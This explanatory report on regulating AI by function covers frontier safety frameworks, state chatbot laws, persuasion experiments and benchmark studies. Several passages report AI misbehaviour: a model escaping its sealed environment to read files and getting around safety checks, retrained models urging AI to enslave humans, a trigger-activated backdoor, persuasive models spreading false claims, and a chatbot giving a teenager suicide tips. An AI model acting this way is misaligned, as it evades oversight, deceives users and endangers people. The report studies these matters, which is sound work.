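New York's legislature took a similar approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model that, without meaningful human involvement, committed an act that would be a serious crime if a person committed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

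Both states define their categories by how a model causes harm, regardless of the product's purpose. If an intruder directs a coding assistant at every step, the attack might fall outside California's definition because a person oversaw it. The same attack by an agent working alone would count if it did enough damage.

SB 53 gives company policies some legal force, since a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, and states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it doesn't adopt any statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic might therefore be able to break a commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy without violating the law.

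### Who chooses the domains

Critics object that companies decide which dangers count. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The measurability requirement is convenient for companies because it lets them leave out dangers that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI would reply that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. It also keeps a separate list of "Research Categories" for dangers it is still studying.

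Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also have to assess manipulation and cyber offence, whether or not their own policies mention them. This helps explain why Anthropic tests for manipulation under its compliance framework even though its main policy has no threshold for it.

None of the three lists includes diagnosis. Anthropic did test Mythos 5.1 on health questions, but it reported the results in the system card's capabilities section, alongside coding and office work. The companies argue that these policies cover only catastrophes and that other rules deal with everyday mistakes, but everyday mistakes can add up. A quarter of American adults, roughly 65 million people, use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. If wrong answers killed a hypothetical one in 100,000 of them, about 650 people would die. None of those deaths would count under SB 53, because each would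 be a separate incident and none would involve the kinds of conduct it lists. Leaving diagnosis to other regulators is reasonable if they regulate it, but the FDA hasn't yet reviewed a general chatbot.

### Who judges whether a model has crossed

The companies also decide when their own models have crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors' models, they need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing the directors. Unless the Trust asks for a review, outsiders must review a risk report only if it covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic can therefore release a report without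 outside review if it decides that the model falls short of that threshold and the Trust doesn't ask for one.

Outsiders see some of the evidence. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days on tasks related to AI research, without payment, but its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) also examined Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, which supports Anthropic's judgement on one of the two ways to cross that threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, similarly faults Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

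Companies have sometimes decided against their own commercial interest. Anthropic treats models as CB-1 without proof that they qualify, and OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in a model it hadn't yet released. This caution is voluntary, however, and a company under more pressure from competitors could interpret the same evidence differently.

### Autonomy without a domain

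None of the three policies has a separate domain for general autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. AGORA's database entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy as a separate domain in the 2024 original. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the level it first chose didn't justify the stricter safeguards. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and self-replication among its Research Categories.

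This makes sense because autonomy does harm by making other abilities more dangerous, so a company can count it when it rates hacking or AI research. An agent that can plan a whole break-in should get a higher cyber rating than one that can only write a script. But autonomy can also cause problems in tasks unrelated to any listed danger. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a security flaw to read files beyond the sealed environment it was supposed to work in. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Its own monitoring also found rare cases of the model getting around safety checks to finish a user's task.

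Anthropic's misalignment threshold comes closest to covering this behaviour. It depends on what the model can do, how much people rely on the system, and what the system can access. The same model might cross the threshold when it helps run Anthropic's research but not when it is used in a chat window, so a developer has to assess this risk by considering the model and its job together.

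## Can persuasion be regulated as a function?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but they disagree about whether to track persuasion, the ability the campaigner wants from a chatbot. Persuasion is harder to classify than diagnosis or code repair. Diagnosis concerns a person's health and produces the name of a condition or advice about what to do next. Code repair produces code that a programmer can run. Persuasion can concern any subject, and its output looks like any other writing.

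Suppose a voter asks a chatbot what a higher minimum wage would do to small shops. A fair summary of the evidence might change how she votes. If a campaigner sends her the same summary, it is campaign material. To tell the two apart, a regulator would have to know who chose the words and why.

Changing someone's mind isn't a harm in itself. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave their views on policy proposals and then discussed them with a randomly chosen model for two to ten messages. The experiment measures how closely the resulting changes in opinion match those from Deliberative Polls, events where ordinary citizens debate proposals and report their views before and after. This is a sensible way to separate healthy influence from unhealthy influence, but it works only on topics that a Deliberative Poll has already covered.

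### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the subject. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular side and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using another language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

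Several changes made the models more persuasive. In one, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would shift opinion most.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points out of 100 | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when their later training was the same |
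| A reward model chooses the replies (open models) | 2.3 | The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | The share fell from 78% to 62% in one version of GPT-4o |
| OpenAI's own retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 | The share fell by 12.5 percentage points |

Post-training (further training after the main run) raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%, both in relative terms. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

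The instruction to use facts made models more persuasive because it led them to make more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. False claims seem to have been a by-product, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. But the researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

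These results complicate regulation. With a reward model, an open model of 8 billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a compute threshold would miss some of the most persuasive models. The most effective technique was to supply a lot of information, which good teachers also do, so a rule against psychological tricks wouldn't cover it.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

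In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' performance.

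Only shorter, slower replies closed the gap. The model normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words and made it wait roughly a minute and a half, like a human typist, it tied with the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

A speed limit on a model's output would therefore weaken persuasion without anyone having to identify which outputs are persuasive. Applied to a whole chatbot, though, it would also cut short answers to patients and make programmers wait for their code. It would make sense only for a product designed to talk to voters.

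Disclosure looks like a weak remedy. The researchers note that labels identifying a message as AI-generated have not been found to reduce its effect. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

It is less certain how much these effects matter outside a survey. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A 1.9-point shift on an agreement scale also doesn't equate to 1.9% of the vote. Participants had agreed to a political conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign.

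Changing people's behaviour is a harder test of persuasion than changing their opinions. In the last of the four experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 21 pence more per person, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that included petitions.

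### Three answers to the same problem

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework treated persuasion as a separate function of its models and rated it from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company dropped the persuasion category, although its recent models had already reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI explained that its rules already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views and that it builds safeguards to support this ban. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely on its terms of service, which restrict use in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations.

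Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion wasn't even on the list of dangers OpenAI was still studying. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI requires a tracked danger to be measurable, and persuasion can easily be measured. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a trial in which models from four companies argue against people's stated views on the minimum wage or immigration. OpenAI's better argument is that the harm is neither immediate nor irreversible, and the fading of persuasion's effects partly supports this. But the restriction on campaigning that OpenAI chose instead looks weak. Most political consultants in the industry association's poll use ChatGPT, so either the restriction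 is narrower than it sounds or OpenAI seldom enforces it.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a critical level for "harmful manipulation" to its framework. Version 3.1 still lists it under misuse, next to weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes contexts. The definition excludes ordinary persuasion because it requires both a large effect and a high-stakes context.

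Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory. A study the company described in March (Google DeepMind, 2026) measured efficacy, meaning whether the model changes people's minds, and propensity, meaning how readily it uses manipulative tactics. The study compared chatbots under explicit and non-explicit steering with a group without AI. Measuring both efficacy and propensity is wise, because a model that persuades with many facts might score high on efficacy and low on propensity.

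Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Lawmakers justified the ban by saying that such techniques undermine people's autonomy and free choice. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

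The ban can apply to a general chatbot whose maker never mentioned politics, because an effect is enough. But proving all the conditions together is hard. If a campaign's chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date, the deception and the lost vote are fairly clear. If it makes 37 claims in favour of a tax cut and a third of them are wrong, a regulator would have to show that the technique was purposefully deceptive, that it impaired the voter's judgement and that the voter suffered significant harm. The ban covers the worst cases, but probably not most of what the experiments measured.

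### Companionship

American states have had more success with two functions that resemble persuasion in relying on influence over the user. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines one as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts three groups:

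- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity, internal research or technical assistance
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or sex
- stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or tend to elicit emotional responses.

The word "only" in the first exemption matters most, because it means that a dedicated coding assistant is exempt but a general chatbot that both fixes code and consoles users isn't. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that the statute probably captures most general-purpose language models, because it covers products based on what they can do, while the EU AI Act mostly classifies them by their intended purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* interprets the statute a little more narrowly, as focused on foreseeable use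 in emotional contexts.

The operator of a covered chatbot must maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would be misled. When it knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone the operator injures by breaking these rules can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The definition is broad, but the duties mostly apply to particular moments in a conversation, so they barely affect other uses.

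In September 2026 Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported it.

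*SB 1119* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers a version of the bill that kept the definition from SB 243. That version also required operators to prevent chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child, with some exceptions, and from being "excessively sycophantic", which means flattering a user for engagement so much that it is likely to impair the user's judgement. If the patient with tightness in her chest were 15, this text would limit one function of a general chatbot for her and leave the rest available. The sycophancy rule comes close to a ban on manipulation, but it covers only children and only one tactic.

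A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a blunter bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the bots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). Connecticut has since adopted a similar law, one of twelve state companion bot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Connecticut's law forbids offering minors a companion bot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, including "offering mental health services." Since almost any language model can attempt that, a provider may have to prove that its safeguards work or keep minors out.

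### Therapy

Illinois regulates therapy as a service, whether or not it involves AI. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* of 2025 forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, detect emotions or make treatment plans that they haven't reviewed. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

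The Act clearly covers a company that advertises an AI therapist, but it is much less clear whether it covers a general chatbot that comforts a user after a divorce. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health, and many comforting conversations could count as improving it. But the Act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that don't purport to offer therapy, and a chatbot's maker would argue that this describes its product. The definition of "therapeutic communication" applies only in a clinical or professional setting, but the Act uses that term to restrict licensed therapists, not chatbot companies. So a therapist's own chatbot faces tighter limits than a general one that thousands of lonely people use.

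Other lawmakers have chosen different tests, which *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts by type. The last column below is an assessment of how each test would treat a chatbot like ChatGPT.

| Measure | What defines the function | Would it cover a general chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | The ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably |
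| New York's companion law | Remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up personal conversation | Only if the product does all three |
| The GUARD Act, a federal bill | A design or marketing aimed at simulating a relationship | Probably not as a companion, unless its maker promotes it as one |
| Illinois's therapy Act | Offering therapy without a licensed professional | Unclear |
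| HB 2100, a Pennsylvania bill | Conversation like a therapist's that makes users reasonably believe they are getting treatment | In some conversations |

Exemptions can matter as much as definitions. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that an exception for web applications in several state bills could exempt Meta and Google, whose chatbots are among the most popular.

The most prominent enforcement effort, against Character.AI, has relied on older law. The company let users chat with invented characters, some of which presented themselves as psychologists and doctors. Several states began investigating after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide, and they identified possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The company later went bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children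 and users' private conversations in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### What a law can point to

These laws work best when they regulate something an official can observe without judging anyone's state of mind. The easiest thing to observe is a claim, such as a bot saying it is a licensed therapist. At least eight states, some of which may also have broader companion laws, now have statutes on mental health bots that restrict such claims. Colorado's companion law also covers claims to be a dietitian or lawyer. A rule about claims is easy to enforce, but a maker can avoid it by not making the claim while its product does the same work.

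An audience is also fairly easy to define, although someone has to find out who belongs to it. Most companion laws protect users whom the provider knows, or has reason to know, are minors. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, which means collecting more information about every user.

Regulators can identify a function from a model's output only when the text makes its purpose clear. A message that encourages suicide is recognisable in almost any conversation, and a diagnosis usually is too. An argument for a tax cut can't be recognised as persuasion from its wording alone, because a civics teacher, a campaign and a neutral chatbot might all produce it.

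The remaining option, the setting, seems the best way to define the campaigner's function. A campaign that puts a chatbot in front of voters knows what it wants from them, so regulators don't have to infer a purpose from the text. The law could require the campaign to keep transcripts, check the chatbot's claims and limit the length and speed of its replies. The EU AI Act already makes a similar distinction by treating systems meant to influence votes as high-risk.

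The experiments give a reason to have stricter rules for campaign chatbots that talk to voters than for AI that only drafts campaign messages. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model wrote. A stricter class for automated conversation would be easy to define and would leave the campaigner's dozen text messages under the ordinary law on fraud and elections.

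A class based on setting would not cover a voter who asks her usual chatbot about the minimum wage, because no campaign is involved and nobody has declared an aim. Reporting their 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debate simply by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Only the developer can see or change that choice, so any rule about it would have to apply to the developer or the model, however the law classifies campaign software.

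## Are diagnosis, coding and persuasion separate abilities inside a model?

A law can define a campaign chatbot by its setting without referring to the model behind it. If regulators want separate duties for diagnosis, coding and persuasion, they also need to know whether a company can change one of these abilities without changing the others. All three come from one set of weights, but they could in principle be unrelated, just as three films on one hard drive can be.

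Researchers compare the scores of many models on many tests to see whether abilities rise together. They also retrain one model on one task to see what else changes.

### How a common factor works

Psychologists have long used the first approach on people. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the idea to AI by treating each model release as a person taking an exam. It covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Krakauer points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. A general-purpose model can therefore do many things without having a general factor.

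An example with invented scores shows the method. Five models each take three tests, one for each user's function, marked out of 100. The number in brackets is how many steps a model scored above or below the test's average, where one step is 5 points in diagnosis and persuasion and 10 points in code repair.

| Model | Diagnosis | Code repair | Persuasion | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
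| A | 60 (−2) | 30 (−2) | 20 (−2) | −2 |
| B | 65 (−1) | 50 (0) | 35 (+1) | 0 |
| C | 70 (0) | 60 (+1) | 25 (−1) | 0 |
| D | 75 (+1) | 40 (−1) | 30 (0) | 0 |
| E | 80 (+2) | 70 (+2) | 40 (+2) | +2 |

The correlation between diagnosis and code repair is 0.7. Multiplying each model's two step counts and adding the results gives 4 + 0 + 0 − 1 + 4 = 7, which is then divided by 10, the total for diagnosis paired with itself. The other two pairs of tests also have a correlation of 0.7.

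Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three tests that captures the most variation between models. Because the correlations are equal here, the weights are too, and the sum captures (1 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 80% of the variation. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the variation specific to each test and would attribute 70% of the total variation to the common factor. Even with three unrelated tests, the first principal component would capture about a third of the variation, so researchers have to compare their percentage with what chance would produce.

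The common factor ranks E first and A last, and doesn't distinguish between B, C and D. Yet the patient should choose D, the programmer should choose C and the campaigner would want B. A regulator with only the general score would treat these three models as identical.

### What the score studies found

In the best-known early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks. They found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, that together explained much of the difference between models. They concluded that language models have several distinct abilities rather than one.

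Burnell and colleagues' sample was small and predates nearly every chatbot now in use. The number of factors also depends on which tests and models researchers choose. In the same year, Ilić used a different set and found a single general factor. Even if Burnell and colleagues were right about the number, their factors don't match the categories a regulator would use. Answering the patient's question about her chest takes both comprehension and reasoning, and so does fixing a broken login page.

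*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a larger set of scores and found that the first component captured about half the variation. The large weights in that component were all positive and similar in size. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had a weight of 0.30, the coding test Aider polyglot had 0.29, and the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath had 0.19. A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that benchmarks in different categories had a median correlation of 0.68, close to the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. A model's mathematics scores therefore help a great deal in predicting its coding scores.

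A second, weaker component only just stood out from random data. It had positive weights for tests of long computer tasks and negative weights for tests of vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as that of Claude, Anthropic's model. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also make its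 models exceptional at mathematics.

What function classes can achieve depends on how models gain their skills. If a skill like hacking develops only when a company invests in it, a company that didn't want its model to be good at hacking could decline to spend money on that. If the skill comes with general improvement, the model would gain it anyway, and a regulator could only restrict how it is used.

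These correlations have several weaknesses as evidence about what happens inside a model. The most serious is that newer models tend to have had more computing power, more data and better training methods, all of which could raise unrelated skills together. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both increase with age. Epoch AI itself warns that correlations come out higher when sparse data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

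Missing data may also make the pattern look neater than it is. No one has run every model on every benchmark, so Epoch filled each gap using scores from the five most similar cases, which probably pushes models towards the common pattern. None of the dozen benchmarks that carry most of the first component's weight tests diagnosis or persuasion, so the study provides much more evidence about coding than about the other two abilities.

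Some evidence on persuasion points the other way. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small open model matched a version of GPT-4o after the researchers optimised the small model for persuasion, so a developer can apparently raise this ability a good deal by working on it directly.

### Uneven performance

A high correlation between tests doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. In the invented table, model E leads on all three tests but scores 80 in diagnosis and 40 in persuasion. If the persuasion test became harder and every model lost 15 points, all the correlations would stay at 0.7, because correlations depend on how the models' scores differ from one another, not on how hard a test is for all of them.

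The same thing happens in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at how often the company's internal coding agents finished researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates, between August 1 and October 18, of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Most regulators would probably classify both tasks as "coding" or "software engineering", so a single class for that function would cover very different levels of reliability.

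Improvement was nevertheless broad. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the increase may not be purely a gain in ability. The gap between 79% and 25% may not purely reflect ability either, because watching a training run may be an easier job.

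*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models for unevenness on easy tasks, using 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, to check whether a model gets the same kind of task right every time. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

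Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This uneven improvement is better evidence for partly separate abilities than the size of the gap, because it suggests that different things limit performance on each kind of task.

The 73% doesn't show how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong during development. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on a different set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. It also notes that scores on other picture tests mix perception with language and background knowledge, and that models can partly solve some items from the wording alone.

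A chatbot could answer questions about the medical literature accurately and still misidentify a rash in a patient's photo. A diagnosis test made up of written cases would not detect this weakness.

The general score also poorly predicts how long a task a model can finish. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted Epoch's index into the length of task that a model should complete 80% of the time. The result was 33 times longer than OpenAI found for the same models on its own research work. He suggests that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and leave out much of the mess of real jobs. If so, the common factor may partly be skill at tasks that suit benchmarks.

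### Hacking skill from coding skill

The overlap matters most where a useful ability and a dangerous one grow together, as repairing login pages and breaking into them may do.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to find and exploit security holes, and that these skills had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It said the same improvements made the model better at both patching holes and exploiting them. Anthropic is best placed to know how it trained the model, but outsiders can't easily check its account.

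OpenAI's results fit this pattern. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed the Critical hacking ability that it could not rule out earlier. Without its safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known weaknesses into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leader in hacking. Astra is a general model that also set records in mathematics and science. OpenAI also runs hacking tests on the versions it sells for programming. The system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI optimised for long coding tasks, includes trials on a simulated network and an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular.

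This evidence makes it seem unlikely that a company could keep improving its model's programming function for years without its hacking ability improving too. It does not prove that the two skills are inseparable, because developers' training data may include plenty of attack code, in which case they taught hacking unintentionally.

### Protein design by general models

Protein design is a cleaner test, because until recently it was done with specialised models such as ESM3 and RFdiffusion. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models can design new protein shapes, and the amino acid sequences to build them, using only reasoning and ordinary code.

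The company tested the designs with the protein firm Onava. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. Specialised models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to send to the laboratory. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for every target. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

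In another experiment, the model rewrote the sequences of the parts of an antibody that grip its target. The new sequences still worked in 128 of 182 cases (70%) for nanobodies, a small type of antibody, and in 179 of 272 cases (66%) for fragments of five antibody drugs. 凤凰网 also reports that on a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

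A general model has thus caught up with a specialised one on some measures but trails it on others. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models' reasoning and code suggest they draw on "math, physics, chemistry, and biological knowledge". That sounds like Epoch's deep world, in which skills learned for other purposes combine into a new one. The written reasoning shows which knowledge the models used, but not how much of it came from training aimed at biology.

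Earlier general models had already shown some of this ability. In 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model beat every earlier model SecureBio had tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks, and excelled at tasks such as running protein design software and reproducing published biological AI tools.

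This weakens the EU's distinction between ESM3 and general models, because a general model with the same skill can fall under systemic-risk rules that don't apply to ESM3. A list of dangerous functions would treat the two models alike, and a company couldn't avoid it by pointing to its model's other functions.

### Training on one task that changes behaviour on others

Scores show which abilities rise together. To find out whether changing one of them changes another, researchers have to intervene.

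In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the retrained model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had picked to bring out the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

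A model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the broader bad behavior. The model that changed seems to have learned something like the intention implied by its examples and applied it beyond code, since an assistant that quietly gives a customer dangerous code is behaving badly in a way that isn't specific to code.

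Medical examples can have the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The work by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

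In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only in medicine, but to do so they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects during training. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave more generally, which fitted the training examples more efficiently and was more stable. This is useful for anyone who wants to regulate by function, because it shows that a company can keep a change to medical behaviour within medicine, but has to aim for that and check that it has worked.

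Emergent misalignment concerns a model's conduct more than its skill, so it doesn't show that diagnosis and coding are a single ability. The emergent misalignment experiments also used deliberately harmful examples, which a careful company would try to keep out of its training data. But milder training can have side effects too, as the experiments on warmer chatbots showed.

### Separate measurement and separate existence

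Regulators can measure a model's functions separately even if those functions are related, just as a nurse can measure pulse and breathing rate separately although running upstairs raises both. The coding agents' success rates, the visual errors and the different ratings that Anthropic gives one model in biology and cyberattacks all show that separate tests produce distinct, informative results. The FDA could set a pass mark for diagnosis before anyone can explain how a model reaches a diagnosis.

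A much stronger claim is that diagnosis is a separate part of the weights, which a developer could improve, freeze or, as some methods attempt, delete without changing the rest. The evidence on hacking and emergent misalignment counts against this claim, but the narrow medical result suggests that developers can sometimes approximate such a separation with effort.

A company that relies on measuring each ability separately therefore has to retest diagnosis after every update, even one aimed only at code, and retesting may not be enough. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The wider misbehaviour appeared only with the trigger too, so even a test with a thousand ordinary questions about symptoms could have missed it.

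## Can a single function be removed from a model?

A developer might prefer to remove a function such as diagnosis altogether, because a model that couldn't diagnose anything wouldn't need its diagnoses retested after every update. Removal would also work better than a filter against someone who has the weights, because they would have to train the ability back in before using it.

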